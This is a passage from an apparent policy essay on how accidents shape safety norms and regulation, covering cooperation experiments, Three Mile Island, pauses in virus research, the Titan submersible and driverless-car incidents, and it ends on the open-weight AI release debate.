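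These expectations also influenced behaviour. On some days, participants said what they would pay in various situations, knowing that one of their answers would count. They offered an average of 34 points if most of the group paid less than 50 and thought that was enough, and 52 if most paid at least 50 and thought everyone should. On the last day, participants could penalise others, and penalised those who had paid less than 50 much more heavily than those who had paid more.

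### When the danger falls

After 14 rounds, the researchers changed the risk. People who went from low to high risk immediately gave as much as those who had faced high risk from the start, but people who went from high to low risk adjusted more slowly. On their first day under low risk, they gave 49.3 points on average, compared with 46.7 for people who had already spent two weeks under low risk.

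Szekely and colleagues attribute the delay to the stronger norm that had formed under high risk. After two weeks of high payments, people had come to expect them from one another, and those expectations still influenced what they paid after the risk fell. The effect was small and temporary. Payments fell by about a third of a point a day, and at that rate the 2.6-point difference would disappear in about eight days.

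The same research group repeated the experiment with 293 new participants in June 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19. *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* (Vriens, Szekely and colleagues, 2024) reports that the real threat hardly made people more cooperative on average, though the researchers had expected it to. Payments rose from 49.6 to 50.4 points, which could be chance, and norm strength rose only from 0.75 to 0.77. The table shows the percentage of groups that reached the threshold.

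| Order of risks | Year | Under low risk | Under high risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low risk first | 2018 | 49% | 67% |
| Low risk first | 2020 | 62% | 81% |
| High risk first | 2018 | 47% | 82% |
| High risk first | 2020 | 31% | 78% |

High risk made groups more successful in every comparison, so this result is solid. The slow adjustment did not recur in 2020, when people cut their payments as soon as their risk fell, to 45.2 points, well below the 50.0 paid by those who had faced low risk from the start. Even in 2018, groups that moved from high to low risk reached the threshold no more often than groups that began with low risk. The evidence that norms outlast a danger is therefore weak. Vriens and colleagues suggest that the pandemic may have taught people to drop precautions once a risk declines, but they call this speculative. The 2020 participants were also younger and more often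 students than those in 2018.

A stronger norm in these experiments is not necessarily a stricter one. A group whose members all expected one another to contribute nothing could score high on norm strength. In 2018, participants' average estimate of what others thought people ought to contribute stayed between 51 and 54 points, whatever the risk. High risk mainly made people agree more closely on a standard they already had. Keeping that standard was sensible, because any contribution beyond the group's 300-point target was wasted.

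The experiment also differs from a unilateralist situation, because a group can make up for a member who doesn't cooperate. If one of the six pays nothing, the other five can still reach 300 by paying 60 each.

### Tight and loose cultures

Szekely and colleagues designed their experiment to test a theory about whole societies. According to the theory, societies that have often faced disease, natural disasters or war develop *tight* cultures, with strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them. A tight culture helps them coordinate in a crisis. Safer societies develop *loose* cultures, which give individuals more freedom but make it harder to respond to a common threat.

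Most of the evidence comes from comparing countries or regions, as in a 2011 study of 33 nations by the psychologist Michele Gelfand and her colleagues. Countries with many disasters may also differ in wealth, religion or government, so these comparisons cannot easily show what caused the stricter norms. The experiment avoids this problem because the researchers set the risk themselves, but a two-week game is weak evidence of how societies respond to centuries of floods and wars.

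The pandemic provides a more realistic test. Vriens and colleagues cite a survey of 43 countries in which most norms stayed the same early in the pandemic, while norms about washing hands became stricter. People may tighten the norms that seem relevant to a danger without becoming stricter in general. If so, an accident in a virus laboratory might change how virologists handle samples but have little effect on how chemists work.

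### From known risks to accidents

In both experiments, the researchers told participants the exact probability of a loss and compared behaviour at two probabilities. Neither experiment staged an accident, so the results support only the claim that people adopt firmer norms when they know a danger is greater. A visible accident might have the same effect if it convinces people that the danger is greater than they thought, but it might have no effect if, for example, they blame bad luck or a single careless person.

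The game could provide a closer test, because chance decided whether members of a group that missed the threshold lost their points. Comparing those who lost points with those who didn't would show whether experiencing a loss changes norms, since both had taken the same risk.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, cites polls in which support for building more nuclear plants fell from 57% a month before the accident to 46% a month after, while opposition rose from 30% to 45%. The accident had injured nobody, so people were probably reacting to what it suggested about future risks. These polls measured opinions about energy policy, not what nuclear engineers expected of one another.

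Some change of opinion after an accident is reasonable. Suppose engineers think a spacecraft's risk of disaster is either 1% or 4% per flight, and consider both equally likely. If the next flight ends in disaster, their confidence in the 4% figure should rise from 50% to 80%, because a disaster is four times as likely at that level of risk. They would then need about 45 safe flights in a row to bring it back to 50%. A group that becomes much stricter after an accident and then slowly relaxes could be learning correctly, provided it relaxes because of a growing safety record and not just because time has passed.

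### Why some disasters change the law and others fade

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984 as part of a theory of how governments come to act. In his account, a new policy needs public attention to a problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics at the same time. A disaster can draw that attention. Advocates then have a limited period, which Kingdon called a *policy window*, to promote a solution they have often prepared long before.

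Another political scientist, Thomas Birkland, defined the term more precisely. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, and it must cause harm or reveal a possible harm. It usually affects a particular place or group, and the public must learn of it at about the same time as policymakers. Birkland calls such events *potential* focusing events, because nobody can be sure beforehand how much attention one will attract. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses his definition to analyse Covid-19.

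*After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress had been deadlocked for fourteen years over proposals for oil-spill legislation. The damage was easy to see, and public anger ended the deadlock by making further delay politically difficult. Three Mile Island had less concrete results, because its effects were hard to see and people were already deeply divided over nuclear power.

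According to DeLeo and colleagues, an event is more influential if it is sudden and severe, if people agree on what caused it, and if the responsible institutions can act. Repeated events can also have an effect that a single event does not. School shootings in the United States attract enormous attention but seldom lead to new policy, partly because each side uses the attention to promote its own explanation and solution.

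Organised groups have a large influence on what happens after a disaster. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) finds that some groups try to widen the debate while others try to contain it. The book *Policy Shock* describes responses to crises that range from cosmetic measures that hide inaction to reorganised agencies and tighter standards.

### How Congress voted after five disasters

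Kahn tested whether disasters make legislators more willing to regulate. Besides Three Mile Island and the Exxon Valdez spill, he studied the contamination of the Love Canal neighbourhood in New York State by an old chemical dump, the 1984 toxic gas leak that killed more than 2,000 people in Bhopal, India, and the 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl.

His data covers 380 votes on environmental issues in the House of Representatives between 1973 and 2002. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, had selected these votes as important and identified the pro-environment side in each. Fifteen of the votes took place soon after one of the five disasters and concerned the same danger. Kahn compared each representative's votes on those fifteen with the same person's other environmental votes that year. This controls for some representatives always favouring regulation more than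 others, and for support being higher in some years.

On average, representatives were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the pro-environment side on votes connected with a disaster. They were also 2.1 points more likely not to vote, perhaps because some wanted to oppose regulation without attracting attention.

Kahn thinks the main reason is that the bills were tougher. After a disaster, committed environmentalists saw an opportunity and proposed more ambitious measures. Sponsors of disaster-related bills took the pro-environment side in 73% of their votes, compared with 57% for sponsors of other bills. When he accounted for the sponsor's voting record up to 1998, the difference in support shrank from 3.3 points to 0.7, which could be due to chance. A disaster can therefore make the law stricter even if no legislator becomes more favourable to regulation, because it changes which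 proposals come to a vote.

The average also hides large differences between accidents. Representatives were 15 points more likely than usual to take the pro-environment side after Love Canal, but 27 points less likely after Chernobyl. Of the fifteen votes Kahn lists, environmentalists won seven of the eight on chemicals, waste and oil, but lost six of the seven on nuclear power. American regulators maintained that their reactors were safer than the Soviet design used at Chernobyl, which gave legislators a reason to see that accident as irrelevant at home.

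The House voted on similar nuclear liability proposals before and after both nuclear accidents, which makes the votes a useful check. Each proposal would have made the industry pay for more of the damage from an accident. Of the 129 representatives who voted in both 1975 and 1987, 25 switched from support to opposition, and only five switched the other way.

These results could easily miss an effect of disasters on the law, because the League's list leaves out most measures that nearly everyone supported, and some of those made regulation stricter. For example, after the Exxon Valdez spill, the House passed the final oil-spill bill by 375 votes to 5, but that vote is not among the fifteen.

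Disasters also widened the divide between representatives, making liberals more likely to support related regulation and conservatives less likely. Representatives who received no campaign money from corporations were 5.7 points more likely than usual to take the pro-environment side. That likelihood fell by 7.5 points for each additional tenth of a representative's funds that came from corporations. Companies may choose to fund politicians who already agree with them, so the money did not necessarily change anyone's vote.

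If firms or laboratories react as these representatives did, an accident will make the cautious ones more cautious and have little effect on the boldest. In the earlier example of ten firms, most of the danger would remain. A law could restrain the boldest firm, but a divided legislature may not pass one.

### Natural disasters in 85 countries

Evidence from one country's legislature gives only limited support for a general claim. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, studied 85 countries whose governments had rated their own progress, from 1 to 5, on 22 activities to reduce the risk from floods, storms, earthquakes and other hazards. The researchers tested whether these ratings improved more between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 in countries that had suffered unusually frequent or severe disasters in the first period.

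About three quarters of the countries reported an improvement, but those with worse disasters than usual improved no more than the others, and if anything slightly less. Chile and Japan both suffered economic losses far above their long-term averages. Chile reported one of the largest improvements of any country, while Japan reported no change, even though its losses included the 2011 earthquake and tsunami.

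This is good evidence that disasters do not automatically lead to better policy. However, governments graded themselves, and after a disaster officials may realize that their earlier grades were too generous. A country could then improve its policies but report no progress. Natural disasters also differ from industrial accidents, because there is often no company to blame and the danger is already familiar. An accident with a new technology could have more influence because people learn something new from it.

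### Problems with learning from accidents

Attention to accidents fades quickly. Kahn found that coverage of the disasters in the *New York Times* fell to almost nothing within three years. Three Mile Island came up 52 times in congressional hearings during the Congress that began in 1979, but three times during the one that began in 1987. A law can survive this loss of interest because it normally stays in force until somebody changes it. Budgets and inspections are easier to cut, but they can also last. A study group at the Stimson Center, a research organisation in Washington, found that domestic spending on counterterrorism peaked at 2.2% of the American federal budget in 2008 and was still 1.8% in 2017, sixteen years after the September 11 attacks.

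New rules may also fit the last accident too closely. Suppose a plant can fail in ten independent ways, each with a 1% chance a year. Its total risk is 9.6% a year. If an accident leads regulators to eliminate one of the ten, the risk falls only to 8.6%. They could reduce it much more by finding and fixing a cause that several kinds of failure share, such as poor training.

DeLeo and colleagues distinguish adjusting existing policy tools from rethinking the causes of a problem. They point out that passing a law after a disaster does not prove that either has happened, because many such laws just give existing programmes more money. By August 2020, Congress had enacted eleven laws in response to Covid-19. These laws paid for testing, supported businesses and helped people who had lost income, but none was intended to prevent another pandemic.

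Overreaction can also cause harm. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant, Japan shut down all its reactors for a time and electricity prices rose sharply. The economist Matthew Neidell and his colleagues estimated that as many as 4,500 more people died from cold because they could not afford as much heating. Estimates of deaths from the radiation are far lower, at around 130 worldwide. This comparison leaves out any accidents that the shutdown prevented, but they would have had to be very serious to justify the shutdown.

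But stricter rules after an accident are not always excessive, because the earlier rules may have been too weak. Companies usually have a strong interest in resisting regulation, while each voter has little reason to study a remote danger. Kahn suggests that a shocking event may help the public overcome this disadvantage.

Slow or hidden harms may never produce a sudden event, but their discovery can be sudden enough to attract attention, as it was at Love Canal. Companies dumped chemicals there in the 1940s and 1950s, and residents began to complain of illness in the 1970s, but the site became national news only when officials declared an emergency in 1978. The law that followed created Superfund, a programme that had spent about $30 billion cleaning up contaminated sites by 2000.

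Very rare disasters are harder to learn from. If a danger has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there is a 90% chance that a century will pass without one. Governments then need to act on other warning signs. When avian influenza spread in the 2000s, human cases rose slowly and the virus never caused a pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues report that American policymakers still used the time to revise their plans for health emergencies and the liability rules for vaccines.

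## What did four accidents change?

Some of the disasters that Kahn studied led to stricter laws and others did not, possibly because of who had the accident. When a typical operator has an accident, others in the field have reason to worry about their own safety, but when the operator was known for taking risks, they can blame its recklessness and carry on as before. Nuclear power, virology, deep-sea tourism and driverless cars offer examples of both. These cases drew wide publicity, so they probably overstate how much an ordinary accident changes.

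### A reactor accident that threatened every reactor

In March 1979 a valve at the Three Mile Island plant stuck open and let cooling water escape from a reactor. The operators misread their instruments as showing too much water in the reactor, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American reactors. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes the partial meltdown as the country's most serious accident at a commercial nuclear plant, although the small releases of radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

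The plant's owner does not seem to have been unusually reckless. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the cooling water. That reactor was running at low power, and they found the leak in time. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors then warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could expose the core, but the company had not passed the warning on to the plants by March 1979. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on more than a hundred interviews, describes safety practices across the industry before the accident as appalling.

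The NRC responded with new requirements for every plant it licensed, covering operator training, emergency planning, radiation protection and control room design. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* lists other lasting changes: at least two NRC inspectors work at each site, plants must report serious events immediately, and the NRC staffs an operations centre day and night. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* finds that federal safety standards became increasingly strict between 1979 and 1985.

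Ahearne (1989), in *Regulatory Impact of the Three Mile Island Unit 2 Accident*, writes that technical professionals at the NRC and in the industry had comfortably resolved problems together, and that the accident ended this relationship.

The industry also began to inspect itself. A presidential commission recommended in October 1979 that the industry develop its own standards of excellence. Within nine months of the accident, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff from other companies, and rates what they find. It keeps the ratings from the public but shares them with the companies' chief executives, who can see which of their peers are doing badly.

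Competent companies paid for this because they were, in the words of Rees's title, "hostages of each other." The accident had put the whole industry's existence in doubt, and a second one at any plant might have closed them all. Suppose 70 reactors each have a 0.1% chance of a serious accident every year. Over ten years, the owner of one reactor has about a 1% chance of an accident at its own plant, but the chance of at least one accident at the other 69 is about 50%. If the public would punish every owner for any accident, a careful owner gains much more from improving the worst plants than from perfecting its own.

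This differs from most unilateralist situations, where much of the harm falls on people who have no influence over the most permissive actor. After 1979, a large part of the expected harm fell on other nuclear companies, which knew how to run a reactor and could put pressure on a bad operator. They could also be frank with one another, because most American electricity companies were regional monopolies at the time and did not lose customers by helping another plant.

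Peer pressure still needed the NRC's support. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter about the company's leadership, and the company's top two executives soon left. Rees considers the industry's self-regulation a surprising success, but INPO might have had much less influence over Peach Bottom if the government could not have closed the plant.

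The main changes have lasted more than four decades, with some gaps. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, criticized the NRC for leaving some of its own high-priority safety issues open for nearly 20 years. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes tighter enforcement after the accident, then a campaign against it by a Republican Congress in the 1990s. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC had allowed the plant to postpone the inspection that would have found the damage. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations, which could undo some of the changes made after 1979.

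The safety record gives modest evidence that the reforms worked. American commercial reactors had operated for a combined 500 years or so before the accident, and they have operated for roughly 4,500 since without another as serious. If the risk had been constant, a single accident would still have had a 10% chance of falling in the first tenth of those years.

### Two pauses in virus research

Virologists have twice paused some of their most dangerous experiments, first without an accident and then after several. The first pause concerned H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it but did not spread easily between people. In 2011 two laboratories reported altering the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu.

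Nobody had fallen ill, but the work caused a worldwide dispute. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025), a federal advisory board first recommended that journals omit details that could help someone misuse the results. In March 2012 the board reversed itself and supported publishing revised versions in full, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other.

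In January 2012, while the board was still considering the papers, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both teams, agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. They later extended the pause, which lasted about a year. The pause was mild because the researchers wrote the terms themselves, limited it to H5N1 and decided when to resume. But they worked in several countries, so their agreement applied across borders in a way that an American funding rule could not.

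In 2014, leading US government laboratories at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported several mishaps. Staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria that were supposed to be inactivated. Vials of smallpox virus turned up that should have been removed or destroyed 35 years earlier. H5N1 had contaminated samples of a much less dangerous flu. Epstein points out that these laboratories' safety procedures should have been among the best anywhere. If they could make such mistakes, ordinary laboratories probably could too.

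That October the government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more harmful, or better at spreading through the air between mammals. None of the mishaps had involved such an experiment, but the U.S. government (2014) said in its published answers to questions about the pause that the mishaps had caused it to reassess the balance of risks and benefits.

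The funding pause was stricter than the voluntary one and lasted longer. NIH initially identified 18 projects that the pause might affect. The government required researchers under contract to stop but only asked those with existing grants to do so. Agency heads could grant exceptions for work urgently necessary for public health or national security. The U.S. government planned a 12-month review, but the pause continued for more than three years.

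The accidents were only part of the cause. After the 2012 dispute, officials had already introduced a special review for funding H5N1 experiments. Epstein notes that a broader policy on research that others could misuse, released in September 2014, had appeared in draft in 2013, before the accidents. The accidents therefore seem to have turned an existing worry about dangerous experiments into a halt, much as Kingdon's idea of a policy window would predict.

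Scientists still disagreed after the accidents. The Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until someone had properly assessed the risks. Scientists for Science replied that such work was essential and that researchers could do it safely. Its members included the leaders of both ferret teams, whose work had started the dispute and who remained among those most willing to continue.

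In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which had funded the ferret experiments, replaced its part of the pause with a review system. A proposal needed review if it was likely to create a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. Reviewers from outside the funding agency considered whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method would answer the same question, and whether the new pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein considers the last test especially important. A pathogen that would never arise outside a laboratory can still escape from one, and studying it does little to prepare for natural outbreaks.

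The system reviewed only four proposals in seven years. HHS approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous part of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Epstein thinks that either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of this research was escaping review. The secrecy of the process made it harder to find out which. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* criticises HHS for approving experiments without telling the public or describing how it decided.

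Covid-19 revived the argument because the pandemic began in Wuhan, a city with a major coronavirus laboratory. According to Epstein, there is no definitive evidence for or against a laboratory origin. The US government issued a broader review policy in 2024. In May 2025, just as that policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for potentially dangerous experiments and prepare stricter rules. Huxiu reports that 40 projects stopped as a result, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

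The July 2026 policy replaced the earlier reviews with a ban on federal funding for seven kinds of experiment. It applies to any pathogen, whereas some earlier rules covered only listed ones. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. Each year, a new review body may check up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that the rules do not apply to their work. But the U.S. Government kept the 2025 suspension in force until agencies had set up the new system. In mid-November 2026, researchers were still waiting for NIH's detailed rules and the affected projects remained on hold, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes.

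Some supporters of tighter control are uneasy about the policy. One longtime supporter, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, told reporters that it could turn out too loose or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) fears that the policy will slow the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

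The earlier policies had the same gap as the 2026 one, and none of them would have covered the privately funded horsepox work. The 2026 policy requires institutions that receive federal money to report any privately funded work of the same kind, but it only encourages laboratories with no federal funding to follow the rules.

The rules were also slow to address the kind of mistake made in 2014. Those accidents involved shipping, storing and handling dangerous material, while the funding pause concerned the design of new viruses. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending the agency's main safety guidelines, which focus on genetic engineering, to all biohazards. The proposal, still a draft twelve years after the accidents, comes much closer to addressing the problems behind them.

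### A submersible outside the rules

OceanGate, a company based in Washington state, took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible called Titan. In June 2023 Titan's carbon-fibre hull imploded during a dive, killing all five people aboard. One of them was Stockton Rush, who ran the company and was piloting the vessel.

OceanGate was the most permissive operator in its field. Companies that run deep-diving submersibles normally pay an independent classification society to check that a vessel's design, construction and maintenance meet published standards. Will Kohnen, who chaired a professional committee on crewed submersibles, said after the accident that OceanGate's Titan was the only uncertified vessel of the ten in the world that could reach such depths. OceanGate had defended its choice not to certify Titan in 2019, arguing that operator error causes most accidents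 and that outside checks slow innovation.

Rush had received clear warnings. In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, wrote a report on safety problems with Titan, and the company fired him. Two months later, more than three dozen people from the industry signed a letter warning Rush that his experimental approach could end in catastrophe and urging him to have the vessel certified.

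Rush's decision resembles the unilateralist's curse because he seems to have been sincere. He risked his own life on the dives, so he presumably believed Titan was safe. Dozens of people who also wanted to explore the deep sea had looked at the same approach and thought it was dangerous. Their disagreement should have made him doubt his estimate. The comparison is imperfect because the people who died were aboard the vessel and the rest of the field was unharmed.

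The US Coast Guard's report of about 300 pages, published in August 2025, concluded that the deaths were preventable. Sea Technology's *USCG Report* lists the main causes as inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection. According to WRTV's *Titan submersible disaster that killed 5 was preventable, Coast Guard says*, the investigators called the company's safety procedures "critically flawed" and found large differences between its written rules and what it did. Michigan Public (2025) reported that they also found Rush had ignored safety warnings and avoided regulation.

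One of the warnings came after a dive in July 2022. People aboard Titan heard a loud bang, and sensors on the hull recorded a lasting change in how it behaved under pressure. The Coast Guard found that OceanGate should have analysed the data and acted on it. Instead, the company kept diving, much as NASA kept launching shuttles after finding damaged O-rings.

OceanGate could do this because it needed nobody's permission. American law requires inspections of submersibles that carry passengers, but the company called its customers "mission specialists", presented the dives as research and operated in international waters. Certification was only an industry norm, which nine of the ten deep-diving vessels followed.

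OceanGate stopped operating after the accident. PBS's *Titan submersible disaster that killed 5 on way to Titanic ruins* describes lawsuits by families and calls for tighter regulation of private deep-sea expeditions. Two years later, certification was still not compulsory for such dives. The Coast Guard made 17 recommendations for closer oversight of submersibles, better coordination between federal agencies and stronger international rules, but these are not binding, and rules for international waters would need the agreement of other governments. Jason Neubauer, who chaired the investigation, still saw "a need for stronger oversight" of operators trying new ideas outside the existing rules, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Scathing report finds Titan sub disaster was preventable*.

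Other operators had little reason to change, because the accident revealed little about them. Suppose people think it equally likely that every operator in a field is careless, with a 2% chance of an accident, or that only the known maverick is, and the others have a 0.2% chance. An accident at the maverick is equally likely either way, so their confidence that everyone is careless should stay at 50%. An accident at one of the other operators is ten times as likely if everyone is careless, so it should raise that confidence to 91%.

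That is a good reason not to distrust certified submersibles, but it does little to justify leaving the law unchanged. If nearly every operator already meets a standard, making it compulsory burdens them very little and mainly affects the operator who refuses.

### Driverless cars, one company at a time

The first widely reported death involving automated driving was in May 2016, before any company ran a driverless taxi service. Joshua Brown's Tesla hit a truck in Florida while its Autopilot software was steering. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Brown used Autopilot for 37 and a half minutes and kept his hands off the wheel for 37 of them. The police blamed the truck driver, and the federal road safety agency said Brown should have been watching. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot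 make rules, looked more closely at how the technology had encouraged him to stop paying attention.

Regulators of driverless cars have mostly treated each accident as one company's problem, contrary to the NTSB slogan "Anybody's accident is everybody's accident."

Uber was one of the more permissive companies. In December 2016 it started testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit California required. When the state revoked the cars' registrations, Uber moved them to Arizona, which had very few rules for self-driving cars and a governor who publicly welcomed the company. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe.

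The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian because Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. The company had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. Uber relied on a human operator to step in, but she was watching a video on her phone. Some months earlier, the company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

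Arizona suspended Uber's testing and let other companies continue. By the end of the year Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had launched a paid taxi service near Phoenix. Uber resumed tests on a small scale in Pittsburgh and sold its self-driving division in 2020. The crash had less effect on the law. California's rules allowing tests with nobody in the car took effect as planned, two weeks after the crash. A bill in Congress that would have exempted many more driverless cars from federal safety standards stalled later in 2018, and the crash may have contributed. In 2021 national regulators began requiring companies to report crashes, but they relaxed some of those requirements in 2025.

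In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise had been expanding fast, and state officials had already asked it in August to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine.

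After its accident, Cruise withdrew its driverless cars nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it later paid fines for incomplete reporting. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024, so the accident ended up removing Waymo's main competitor. Waymo kept its permits, and in March 2024 California allowed it to expand its paid service to Los Angeles.

This gives driverless-car companies a different incentive from the one nuclear companies had after Three Mile Island. A company that expects regulators to punish only the operator at fault can gain customers from a rival's accident, so it has less reason to help the rival avoid one. Punishing every company for one operator's accident would encourage companies to watch one another, but it would be unfair to the careful ones and deprive the public of their services.

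California's latest action was against Waymo, an operator with a very good safety record. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a part of Highway 101 that was closed for construction, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from freeways. The restriction applies to its permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

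Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries, Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The department acted because cars had kept entering construction zones after earlier corrections and restrictions. California took repeated harmless mistakes as evidence that somebody would eventually get hurt, which is the reverse of NASA's response to its damaged O-rings.

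Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere, although California's order applied only in that state. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where Waymo had offered freeway rides, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. This was the second time that year that safety problems had led the company to halt freeway rides in California, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

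However, Waymo's own published comparisons show that its cars have far fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over similar distances. If that advantage also holds on freeways, the restriction could cause more injuries than it prevents, because some passengers will travel in cars with human drivers instead.

But cars can be safer on average over all roads and still be more dangerous on one kind of road. Suppose that Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same miles, and that 5% of the human drivers' crashes would have been on freeways. Waymo's cars could then have crashed 50% more often than human drivers on freeways and 87% less often elsewhere. A regulator would need figures for freeways, and preferably for construction zones, to know whether the restriction makes people safer. California can lift the restriction once the company has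 fixed the problem, so a mistaken restriction should be fairly easy to correct.

### Who could withdraw permission?

In these cases, more deaths did not lead to more regulation. Five people died aboard Titan, the most in any of the cases, but the accident led to the least new regulation. Nobody died at Three Mile Island, in the laboratory mishaps or in the incidents that led California to restrict Waymo.

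The type of operator explains more. Three Mile Island and the government laboratories seemed typical of their fields or better, and the rules that followed applied to many organisations. Titan, Uber and Cruise looked like exceptions, and the consequences fell mostly on those companies. But the pattern is not reliable, because Waymo is the market leader and the restriction still applied only to it.

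The response to an accident also depends on whether an authority already controls permission to operate. The NRC could close a reactor, federal agencies could withhold grants, and California could restrict a permit within a week. Titan needed no licence to dive in international waters, so there was none to withdraw. If this is generally true, accidents mainly tighten control over people already under some control. The most permissive actor may have avoided such control by choosing where to operate or who funds it, as Uber did when it moved to Arizona.

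| Case | Kind of operator | What changed | Who had to comply | Did it last? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Typical | Stricter training, emergency and reporting rules; INPO's inspections | Every American commercial nuclear plant | Largely, with some weak enforcement; regulations under revision since 2025 |
| Laboratory mishaps, 2014 | Leading government laboratories | Funding pause, then reviews of the most dangerous proposals | Mainly researchers with federal funding | Pause gave way to reviews in 2017, which covered few projects; a funding ban followed in 2026, mainly after Covid-19 |
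| Titan, 2023 | The most permissive | OceanGate stopped operating; the Coast Guard made 17 recommendations | Nobody | Certification still voluntary two years later |
| Uber, 2018 | Permissive | Arizona suspended its tests | Uber | Uber sold the division in 2020 |
| Cruise, 2023 | Fast-growing | California suspended its permits | Cruise | General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024 |
| Waymo, 2026 | Market leader with a strong safety record | California barred it from freeways | Waymo | Still in force in mid-November 2026 |

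## Does the least cautious AI developer set the risk, and have incidents changed the rules?

California could restrict Waymo's permits within a week because the company needs the state's continuing permission to drive there. An AI developer can put a model beyond that kind of control by publishing its *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's behaviour. Anyone with a copy and powerful enough computers can then run, alter and share the model, and nobody can recall it.

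Releasing a model with a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers, is close to a pure unilateralist situation. Suppose six companies each train such a model, and five offer it only through a service that refuses harmful requests and bans people who abuse it. If the sixth publishes its model's weights, criminals can use that model instead, and the other five companies' safeguards no longer keep the ability from them.

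Restraint by the leading companies can still give the world time to prepare. Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI risk, estimates in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the best closed models have been about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones for several years. If that gap holds, there will be about six months between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its general release.

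### Weights that nobody can recall

In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot alarmed Washington with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled those of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). Some American officials considered stopping companies in the United States from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others published a letter defending open weights (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first, but OpenAI and Google soon did, leaving Anthropic as the main absentee.

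The signers argued that open models strengthen competition and let organisations keep control of their own data. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) also reports their argument that attackers increasingly use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. The signers conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

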